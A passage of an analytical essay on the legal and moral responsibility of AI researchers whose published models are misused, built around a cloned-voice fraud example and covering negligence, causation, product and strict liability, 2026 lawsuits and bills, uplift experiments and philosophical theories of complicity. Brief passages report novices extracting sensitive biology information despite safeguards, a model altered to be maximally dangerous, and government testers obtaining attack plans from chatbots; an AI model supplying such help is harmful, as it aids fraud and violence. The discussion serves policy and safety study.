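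Either approach depends on the profession having good customs. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on language technology about dual use, meaning the malicious reuse of work not intended to be harmful. Of the 48 who completed the questionnaire, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Asked what they did to prevent misuse, 31.8% said they took no steps. The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was to choose tasks that seemed unlikely to cause trouble. Respondents thought about misuse mainly when planning and writing their papers, and less after submitting them.

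The survey is weak evidence of a custom, because another 208 people started the questionnaire without finishing it, nearly all the respondents were in Europe or North America, and it closed in June 2022, before voice cloning was a familiar means of fraud. But *Recognition Without Mitigation* found something similar more recently among researchers who write hacking agents. The researcher who released her model with only a warning could probably find plenty of colleagues to testify that they would have done the same. The mother's lawyer would then have to rely on *The T.J. Hooper*.

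### Tracing the loss to the breach

To prove factual cause, the mother must first show that the stranger used this model. If he had used a hosted service, its records might prove that. With open weights, the researcher has no record of who used the model, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim of fraud may never learn that AI was involved. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer who fears being sued therefore has a reason to prefer open release, the riskier choice, because it makes the harm harder to trace.

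The mother must identify the model and show that the researcher's carelessness in releasing it caused her loss. If the researcher's only mistake was to omit the watermark, she has to show that a watermark would probably have prevented the loss, which means that her telephone company would have checked for one and the stranger would not have removed it. If the mistake was to release the model at all, she has to show that the stranger would not have made the call with another model.

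Courts sometimes ease this burden. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed her twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. On this reasoning, a jury could connect a careless release to a cloned-voice fraud on rather weak evidence. The mother would probably still need to show that the stranger used the model, since in *Zuchowicz* there was no doubt about which drug the patient had taken.

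### The thief's free choice

Many people's first reaction to the example is that the stranger, not the researcher, robbed the mother. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended something like this reaction in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They imagined a man who drops a lighted cigarette in some bracken. The fire is about to go out when a second man deliberately pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down. In ordinary speech, and in much of the law, only the second man caused the forest fire. For Hart and Honoré, a free, deliberate and informed act that exploits a situation, as the stranger's phone call does, normally breaks the causal chain back to whoever created it.

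Hart and Honoré accepted that someone may be liable for giving another person an opportunity to do harm, if it was her job to guard against it. In *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), an English decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole some jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it. On Hart and Honoré's account, he had not caused the theft, but he was liable because he had a duty to keep thieves out.

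Modern American law reaches such results while accepting that the careless person was a cause. Under section 19 of the Restatement, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably allows someone else to misbehave. Section 34 then limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct negligent. If releasing the voice model was careless, it was because people might use it to impersonate others for money. The mother's loss is an instance of that risk, so the stranger's free choice does not protect the researcher. She would not be liable to a man who fell off a ladder while laughing at a cloned politician, because the risk of such a fall was not what made the release careless.

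Almost everything then depends on what a court considers foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that warnings from AI experts and companies will make it hard to call serious misuse unforeseeable, but they also say the concept is flexible enough for judges to dismiss suits they dislike for other reasons. *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a suit against the makers of the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bombing, may be an example. The Tenth Circuit held that the bombing was unforeseeable even though people had made bombs from such fertiliser before. It reasoned that building one was so complicated that very few people could do it.

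That reasoning works against a researcher who publishes a capability advance. If her model's whole appeal is that anyone can use it to clone a voice from a short recording, she can hardly argue that few criminals would manage it. She would have a stronger defense if the person who misused her work had substantially altered it. Choi thinks misuse is easier to call unforeseeable when a third party has retrained a model so that it behaves quite differently. Ramakrishnan is unsure whether developers should pay when someone has removed the safeguards they installed.

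### Mushrooms, compasses and weights

A victim who cannot prove carelessness may argue instead that the publication was a defective product, since manufacturers can be liable for some defects however careful they were. The main obstacle is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants after eating poisonous ones. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book, because authors might otherwise be afraid to share anything new or uncertain. It also held that the publisher had not been negligent, because publishers have no duty to check whether what they print is true.

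The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, which people use directly as a tool, and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. By this analogy, the researcher's paper is like the book, and her weights are much closer to the compass.

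*Winter* would not fully protect even the paper, because it concerned a publisher that had neither written nor edited the book, while the researcher wrote the paper and knows its contents better than anyone. However, her paper is accurate, and the complaint against her is that others can use it to cause harm. American courts have generally been reluctant to impose liability for accurate but dangerous writing, as the Fifth Circuit was in *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987).

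Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites recent decisions that treated a ride-hailing app and parts of social-media platforms as products, and a California decision that declined to treat social media as one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida held that the chatbot was a product, at least for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The case settled in early 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed that ruling.

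Calling weights a product may not help the mother much. Product liability applies to commercial sellers and distributors, and Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly excludes a developer who gives weights away with no commercial motive. It might cover a company that releases weights to attract customers to its other services. The weights would also have to be defective. In *Gaines-Tabb*, the product claim failed because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. A voice model that clones voices well similarly does what its users expect.

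### Liability without fault

Some scholars would hold AI developers strictly liable for certain harms, meaning that developers would pay whether or not they were careless. The law already applies strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals. The law professor Gabriel Weil is the best-known advocate of applying it to advanced AI. Ramakrishnan reports and disputes several of his arguments.

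Weil mainly objects that negligence law examines precautions and not the decision to go ahead. If scientists know of no way to make a model safe, a court cannot name a precaution that its developer should have taken, and the victim gets nothing. He also expects that victims would struggle to prove that better testing would have prevented their injuries, because nobody can trace a harmful output through the inner workings of a model. A developer who had to pay for all the harm would consider every way of reducing it, including not releasing the model. An English judge took the same view in 1880, in a case about an engine whose sparks had burned a haystack. He said that if the profits from a dangerous machine will not cover the damage it does, people should stop using it.

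Ramakrishnan objects that this ignores benefits the developer does not capture. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft, although it only provided an excellent teacher. Thousands of honest students and their future employers would gain from the same lessons, but the developer would receive little of that gain. As in Volokh's argument about authors, a developer that pays for all the harm from a release but receives a small part of the benefits will withhold releases that would have done more good than harm.

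Weil replies that governments should subsidise AI work that benefits the public and leave developers to pay for the damage. In theory, this gives developers the right incentives for both benefits and harms. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not affect particular decisions. A developer deciding whether its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine would receive the subsidy either way, but would risk paying damages only if the model answered. The subsidy would have to reward each useful capability separately, which no legislature is likely to manage.

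Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence law can consider the decision to release a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. A court could similarly hold that no reasonable person would have released a certain model, whatever safeguards came with it. He seems right, because a developer that told a jury its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent would give the jury reason to ask why it had released the model.

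His argument about very large harms is less convincing. A developer cannot pay more than it owns, so strict liability gives it no reason to care how far the damage exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth $5 billion that could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The company can choose among three sets of precautions, and without any of them the risk of catastrophe is 2%. The last column adds the cost of the precautions to the company's expected loss under strict liability.

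| Precautions | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to the public | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The public would be best off with the comprehensive precautions, but a selfish company under strict liability chooses the basic ones. Ramakrishnan says that a negligence rule would give it a significant incentive to take more precautions, because sufficient care would free it from liability. This works if a court is satisfied with the advanced precautions, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But a court that applied Hand's formula correctly would demand the comprehensive ones, which cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and avert a further $800 million of expected harm.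 The company would then be better off taking the basic precautions and risking bankruptcy. Weil has proposed punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that a developer pays for the larger risk while it still has the money.

For misuse of a widely useful model, Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument, mainly because strict liability would make the researcher pay even when releasing the model was clearly right. But how well negligence works depends on the judges who apply it. He accepts that they may need to dismiss many claims early to avoid discouraging useful releases. If they dismiss nearly all of them, as they have with claims against gun sellers, victims will gain very little from the flexibility he values.

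Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, would protect developers much more. During the debate over SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, he argued that liability should attach only to applications built for particular customers' needs, not to the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and nobody thinks its maker should be liable for the bomb. Ramakrishnan rejects as indefensible the idea that developers should never be liable for misuse. Ng's analogy is reasonable where another business turns a general model into a product, because that business knows what the product is for and can test it. In the voice-cloning case, however, the stranger used the weights himself, so there is no such business to sue. It is also debatable whether a model made specifically to imitate people's voices is underlying technology or an application.

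### The researcher, her employer and her university

People are personally liable for their own negligence, even at work, and employers are also liable for negligence that their employees commit within the scope of their employment. If the researcher wrote and released the model as part of her job, the mother could sue her, her employer or both. In practice the mother would pursue the employer, which has more money and probably insurance. A researcher who trained a model at home and posted it under her own name might have to defend herself alone, because an employer is not liable for an independent project that does nothing to serve the employer's purposes.

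Choi thinks the law could instead come to treat AI developers as professionals, like doctors. Employers can also reduce their legal risk by hiring independent contractors, because they are usually not responsible for a contractor's negligence.

Publishing research is part of an academic's job, so a private university would often be liable for a professor's careless release. Suing a public university is harder, because American states are immune from lawsuits unless they consent. Most have consented in part, often with a cap on damages, and many protect state employees from personal liability for ordinary negligence at work. A doctoral student's position is less clear, since she may be an employee for some purposes and only a student for others.

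A university could also be negligent itself, for example if it had no procedure for considering misuse. Ethics boards may not fill that gap. Under US federal rules on research with human subjects, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained when they assess risks. A board might therefore review the consent forms of the volunteers who recorded their voices without considering how the finished model could harm anyone else. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, only 37.5% of respondents felt positive about the support their institutions gave them to prevent misuse.

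### Suits and bills in 2026

The lawsuits now testing these rules concern companies that run chatbots. By September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced more than 50 suits over deaths and other harms (Dupré 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Thirty had just been filed over a mass shooting in February at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's staff flagged the killer's conversations as dangerous and that the company's leaders rejected a recommendation to tell the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). In December a California judge ordered the release of those conversations (The Canadian Press 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*), but no court has decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

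In a Florida case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow, responding to another of the company's arguments, told the court that the First Amendment does not protect its conduct.

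These plaintiffs have a kind of evidence that the mother lacks. OpenAI stored the conversations, could read them and could close the accounts. Someone who publishes weights never sees what users do with them, so a ruling that OpenAI should have called the police would have little bearing on cases about published weights. A ruling that a developer must build in safeguards before release would matter much more in those cases.

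The plaintiffs have mostly sued companies, and sometimes the people who run them. The plaintiff in *Garcia* sued the two founders of Character Technologies, both well-known AI researchers, over a product they had sold rather than anything they had published.

Congress is also focusing on companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators have discussed a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It appears to be the bill announced in November in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*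 (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) says the act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording suits an AI agent that hacks into a bank on its own initiative, but it fits poorly when a thief asks a voice model to imitate a man's voice.

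## How much a publication contributes to the harm

Many researchers in the position of the one in the voice-cloning example would say that the fraud would have happened anyway, because other groups were working on the same method and, without her model, the stranger would have downloaded another a few months later. In a negligence suit, this is an argument about factual cause. As a moral defence, it concerns the publication's marginal contribution, which is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without it.

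### The cost of publishing first

Suppose that a new voice-cloning method, once public, causes ten frauds a month that the criminals could not have committed without a cloned voice. A researcher is ready to publish it. If she holds back, a rival will publish the same method after 6 months with probability 0.8, and otherwise after 36 months, so the average delay is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 36 = 12 months. Publishing now therefore brings the misuse forward by an average of 12 months, which adds an average of 120 frauds.

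In this example, her defence that someone else would have published is true, but it shows only that she did not add all the frauds the method will ever make possible. She still adds 120 frauds on average. She has an 80% chance of adding 60 and a 20% chance of adding 360, so a researcher who considers only the most likely outcome will underestimate her expected contribution by half.

The example so far has assumed that nobody reacts to the frauds. Suppose instead that publication, whoever does it, prompts banks and telephone companies to develop defences, which are ready 18 months later. If the researcher publishes first, both the frauds and the defences start earlier. She might also give the banks a detector with her paper, so that the defences are ready after 12 months. The table gives the average number of frauds she adds by publishing first, counted over a period long enough for the defences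 to be in place whoever publishes.

| Frauds the defences stop | Ready after 18 months, whoever publishes | Ready after 12 months if she publishes, 18 if the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 |
| Half | 60 | 30 |
| All | 0 | −60 |

In the bottom right cell, early publication prevents 60 frauds. In the cell to its left, it changes only when the frauds happen and who the victims are. But the researcher should not take credit for defences that were coming anyway. If the banks already knew about voice cloning and were going to halve the frauds 18 months from now whatever anyone published, publishing early would add 102 frauds.

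Nobody can measure most of these inputs well. Even the figure of ten a month would be a guess, since victims may not realise that a voice was cloned. The rival's timing matters a great deal. If the chance of early publication is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the average delay is 21 months and she adds 210 frauds. For AI in general, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) the gap has been shrinking. But an average gap in general ability is weak evidence of when a particular method will appear.

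The rival's plans may also depend on hers. He might hurry if he hears that she is about to publish, or he might agree to wait if she explains that the banks need another six months. A researcher who has never tried to find out has little basis for saying that her rival would have published anyway, especially since she would like it to be true.

### George, the bandits and the two gunmen

If a rival is certain to upload an identical model on the same afternoon, the researcher's marginal contribution to the harm is zero, but she may still be to blame.

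The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health with small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples who will probably push the research harder. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would say that George should obviously accept. Williams objects that this ignores a special responsibility that people have for their own acts and do not have for anyone else's.

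He connects this idea with integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to show how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. That concern does not help much with the voice model, because George is being urged to act against his convictions, whereas the researcher wants to publish. The point about special responsibility does apply to her, because uploading the model would be her act, whatever the rival plans to do.

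Williams also considers whether George might set a bad precedent, and dismisses the worry because George's decision is not public enough to influence anyone. But publications are public, and researchers copy one another's release practices, so a researcher who publishes may set a precedent with considerable effect.

Jonathan Glover defended the opposite view in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, he held that an act that truly makes no difference to the outcome is not wrong, but that people are far too quick to believe their own acts make no difference. One mistake is to judge a harm by its size relative to the whole problem. The researcher's 120 frauds are few compared with all the AI-related scams reported to the FBI in a year, but 120 people still lose their savings.

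Another mistake is to treat a very small harm as no harm. Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a lunch of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one lunch, he has harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager notices the loss of any single bean, but all the lunches are still gone. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, which is one lunch.

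This reasoning applies to research that advances in small steps. If a thousand papers each make cloned speech imperceptibly more convincing, and together they lead to 500 more frauds, each paper's average share is half a fraud. The reasoning does not settle the case of the identical models, because a second copy of the same model adds nothing to the first, whereas the beans the bandits take add up to a whole lunch.

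Derek Parfit discussed harms of this second type in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, even though neither made a difference to whether he died. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it alone makes nobody worse off. So if two researchers upload the same model on the same afternoon, neither escapes blame just because the other uploaded it too.

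Parfit's principle is harder to apply to the original example, in which the rival has not published yet. Both gunmen fired, but only the researcher has released the model, and her excuse is a prediction about what the rival will do. For some acts, such a prediction is no excuse. A pickpocket cannot defend himself by saying that another thief was working the same train, because the passenger had a right to keep his wallet whatever other thieves would have done.

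Publishing research is different, because it does not in itself violate anyone's rights. The main objection is that it adds to the risk of fraud, so good evidence that it adds very little is a defence. Replaceability reduces the harm that counts against the release and may be enough to justify it. But it does not remove blame from a researcher who had no grounds for predicting that her model would add little risk, or who hoped that people would use it to steal.

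### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) think a researcher should disregard a rival's plans entirely and ask what decision she would want the whole field to make, rather than what difference her own decision makes. If every laboratory publishes because it expects another to, they all release work that they could have withheld by acting together.

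Glover had rejected a similar test, "What if everyone did it?", because it is unclear how to describe what everyone is doing. The act could be described as publishing AI research, releasing voice models, or releasing a voice model with a detector when a rival is six months behind, and the answer may differ for each description. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some strands of AI research need separate treatment, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Their test seems right for a conference or funding body writing rules for many people. A researcher whose restraint nobody will imitate also has to consider what that restraint would achieve, and how long patients who have lost their speech would wait for the model.

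The rest of their framework compares what a publication gives attackers with what it gives defenders. It covers only the effect on misuse, not the other benefits of science. Attackers gain little from a publication if they could discover the same thing themselves or get it from other criminals, or if they cannot understand or use it. Those who gain most are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

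Different parts of a publication enable different people to misuse it. An intelligence agency could probably build a voice model without the researcher's help. A skilled programmer could build one from her paper, but someone without those skills would need her model's weights. Since 2020, coding agents have increased the number of people who can build a working model from a paper.

How much defenders gain from a publication depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many people will work on it once they hear, whether a solution exists, and how much it costs to deploy that solution wherever it is needed. Most of these factors favor defenders when the flaw is in software, because a company can often write a repair within weeks and send it to its users automatically. Defenders gain less from learning about flaws in locks, which are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published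 a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

AI researchers borrowed arguments from computer security. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that the delay was futile. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws usually wait only about a month before publishing. Other researchers argued that defenders needed access to such models to study them.

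Shevlane and Dafoe considered the comparison with computer security misleading because AI misuse so often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch or would want to. Automatic detection might help, but it could require companies to monitor private calls, it would sometimes flag genuine ones, and attackers can train their models to evade it. The defenders are also often large technology companies with many AI researchers of their own, so they may not need the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

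They expected AI misuse to fall nearer the top row of the table above than the bottom. They gave reasons but no measurements, and most measurements by other researchers since then concern attackers.

### Experiments on what AI adds

Researchers who study how much a model contributes to harm usually measure "uplift". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Much of this work is on biological weapons, where the harm could be very large.

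In the most realistic experiment, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without some of their usual safeguards. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

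With so few successes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Those models therefore probably did not provide a very large benefit, but they may have provided a modest one.

Novices gained much more from AI when they worked at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on biology questions and problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

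One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think assessments that rely on this barrier give a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His success shows that a determined amateur can sometimes overcome the barrier, though making explosives differs from growing a virus.

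Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested how well non-experts could plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used a search engine, another used an AI model that had not yet been released, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise their work. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert's, but the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. An earlier RAND experiment with 15 teams, which Gupta and colleagues describe, found no significant effect of AI on plans for biological attacks.

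Newer models have far surpassed the 2025 models used in the laboratory and computer experiments, so the modest laboratory result may already be out of date. More importantly for authors, all these experiments compare having AI with not having it, whereas a developer deciding whether to release weights needs to know what her model adds to the models people can already use.

### What open weights add to other models

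Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how much biological capability the release would add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested a version that they had altered to be as dangerous as they could make it. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It was generally somewhat better than rival open-weight models, and it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 in outside tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. They probably overstated gpt-oss's advantage over the rival models, because they had not altered those models in the same way.

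This method may have the problem illustrated by Glover's bandits. If every developer compares its model with the best one already available, each may truthfully report a small addition, but the total may be large after ten releases, and no developer would have found a reason to stop. Comparing a model with what was available two or three years earlier would show the accumulated change, although no single developer would be responsible for all of it.

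It is a mistake to measure a model's abilities without comparing them with those of existing tools. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations of open-weight models still do not make this comparison systematically. Even a careful comparison may miss some effects because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Sexual deepfakes provide better evidence about misuse outside the laboratory. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a hosted service, having filtered explicit images out of its training data, and checked what users asked for. The researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August,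 with a filter that users could switch off, and within months online communities were using altered versions to make such images. The contrast suggests that how developers release a model matters a great deal, but the two systems also differed in their training data, so openness cannot explain all of the difference in misuse.

Kamachee and colleagues found that a few open-weight models also dominate the making of sexual videos, but this is weaker evidence about marginal contribution. On the largest site for sharing such models, one family accounted for about 94% of the sexual videos and about 91% of the others, so it may simply have been the most popular overall. If its developer had not released it, some users would have switched to the next best. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who release capable video models without filtering the training data or adding adequate safeguards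 "foreseeably contribute" to the abuse. The claim about foresight is reasonable, but the figures do not measure how much abuse any one release added.

### Routes to AI-enabled terrorism

The evidence is thinnest for terrorism, because researchers cannot compare attacks that have not happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. Stephen Casper, one of its four authors, told the *Harvard Gazette* that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic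 AI risk?*).

That prediction is plausible, since attackers will presumably avoid a model that refuses to help them. But it covers two different routes, and a terrorist who could not take one might take the other. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* is more sceptical. It argues that many of the feared uses are still hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. But a free model that anyone can alter is both cheap and adaptable, so this argument may be less reassuring than it sounds.

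Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, say in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) that they began using AI years ago. Juelich, another of the Belfer authors, also reports that in November the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The developer of an open-weight model used in an attack could cite that result as evidence that the attackers would have managed without its model. This argument would be weaker if the attackers had needed many weeks of help, because the company behind a hosted chatbot might have cut them off in that time.

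## Complicity in moral philosophy

Even if the researcher knew exactly how many additional frauds her voice model had led to, she would not know whether she shared in the wrongdoing or the thieves alone were responsible. Philosophers have developed theories of complicity to answer that question, though some scientists have denied that the question applies to them.

### Bridgman's exemption for scientists

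In 1947, J. Robert Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin" by building the atomic bomb. His former teacher Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, disagreed, as Jalloh (2024) recounts in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*. "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God," Bridgman said. "He put the facts there." Bridgman also argued that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so scientists could accept no handicap, and a limit on their tools or subjects was unthinkable.

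In the best-known reply, *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas accepts that a job can lighten a person's ordinary duties. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them, but no one in science has the job of taking over researchers' ordinary duties.

Bridgman may have meant that knowledge matters more than anything else. Douglas objects that parents do not hand over their children for chemical testing, although controlled tests on people may be the only way to learn fully what a substance does to them. Bridgman may instead have meant only that worrying about consequences would hamper science enough to leave everybody worse off. Douglas answers that somebody has to do the worrying, and that often only the scientists can. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Hans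 Bethe investigated whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and he found that it could not. An outsider would not have known to investigate this. If overseers took over this work, they would have to follow each project at every stage and have the power to change it, so scientists would lose the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect.

Douglas concludes that scientists have the same duties as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. She adds that it is unusually easy to tell what a scientist should have foreseen, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work. A researcher whose paper lists dubbing and speech therapy among the uses of her model has already considered how strangers might use it, so she can hardly claim that she could not have foreseen dishonest uses.

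Jalloh thinks Douglas oversimplifies Bridgman's position. On his reading, Bridgman wanted scientists to consider only scientific values while doing science, but left them free to take on other responsibilities as citizens. For the Manhattan Project, Bridgman measured how uranium and plutonium behave under high pressure. In 1946 he wrote to Bethe about a coming bomb test at Bikini Atoll, worried that the argument that the bomb would not explode the ocean might be weak. He remarked that an exploding ocean would not much affect a world of dead men, and was most troubled that the public might find out about the risk and turn against science.

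Even if Jalloh is right, the exemption does little for the researcher. She should judge whether her model works by the evidence, not by her fear of fraud. But uploading the weights affects other people, and it needs the same kind of justification as any risky act. Her paper is a harder case because sharing results is part of a scientist's job. Douglas agrees that it is, but still thinks researchers must consider which results to publish. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, she says that someone who released an engineered virus would be the most to blame, but that the scientists whose work he used might also be to blame, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee.

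### Contributing through another person's choice

Recklessness explains how the researcher could be at fault for releasing the model. Holding her responsible for the theft is a further step, because another adult freely chose to commit it.

The legal scholar Sanford Kadish thought that complicity exists as a separate idea because of this problem. Like Hart and Honoré, he held that nobody causes another person's free act. According to Bazargan-Forward's *Complicity* (2017), Kadish reasoned that a person who acts under an influence could always have made the same choice without it, so the influence can make the choice more likely but cannot cause it. On this view, the researcher does not cause the theft. If she is responsible for it, that is because she has in some way extended her will to the thief's act. This applies to a researcher who hopes people will steal, but not to one who regrets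 that some will.

The legal philosopher John Gardner started from the idea that people have to justify their own actions, which include contributing to what others do. On this view, if a thief uses published research to make a fraudulent telephone call, the thief has to justify the call and the researcher has to justify supplying the means for it. The thief's responsibility does not excuse the researcher from justifying her own contribution.

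Bazargan-Forward doubts that accomplices need a special theory. Suppose a man wants an enemy dead and asks a friend to kill him, thinking there is a 60% chance the friend will do it. Suppose instead that he builds a machine with a 60% chance of killing the enemy. If the enemy dies, the man seems equally to blame in both cases, even though the friend chose freely in the first. Bazargan-Forward also thinks Kadish's position depends on treating free choices as events outside ordinary causation, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that people choose with their brains.

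In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) defends a similar view using characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will take revenge. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as much to blame for the killing as if he had fired a gun with an 80% chance of hitting. On Blomberg's view, Omar is also fully to blame, and this does not reduce Stringer's blame.

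The researcher with a grudge against the banks is in Stringer's position, except that she does not know who will commit the crime. If enough people download the model, she can be surer that somebody will steal than Stringer was that Omar would kill. Blomberg also thinks that people can be responsible for another person's wrong through recklessness or negligence, but that they are then less than fully to blame.

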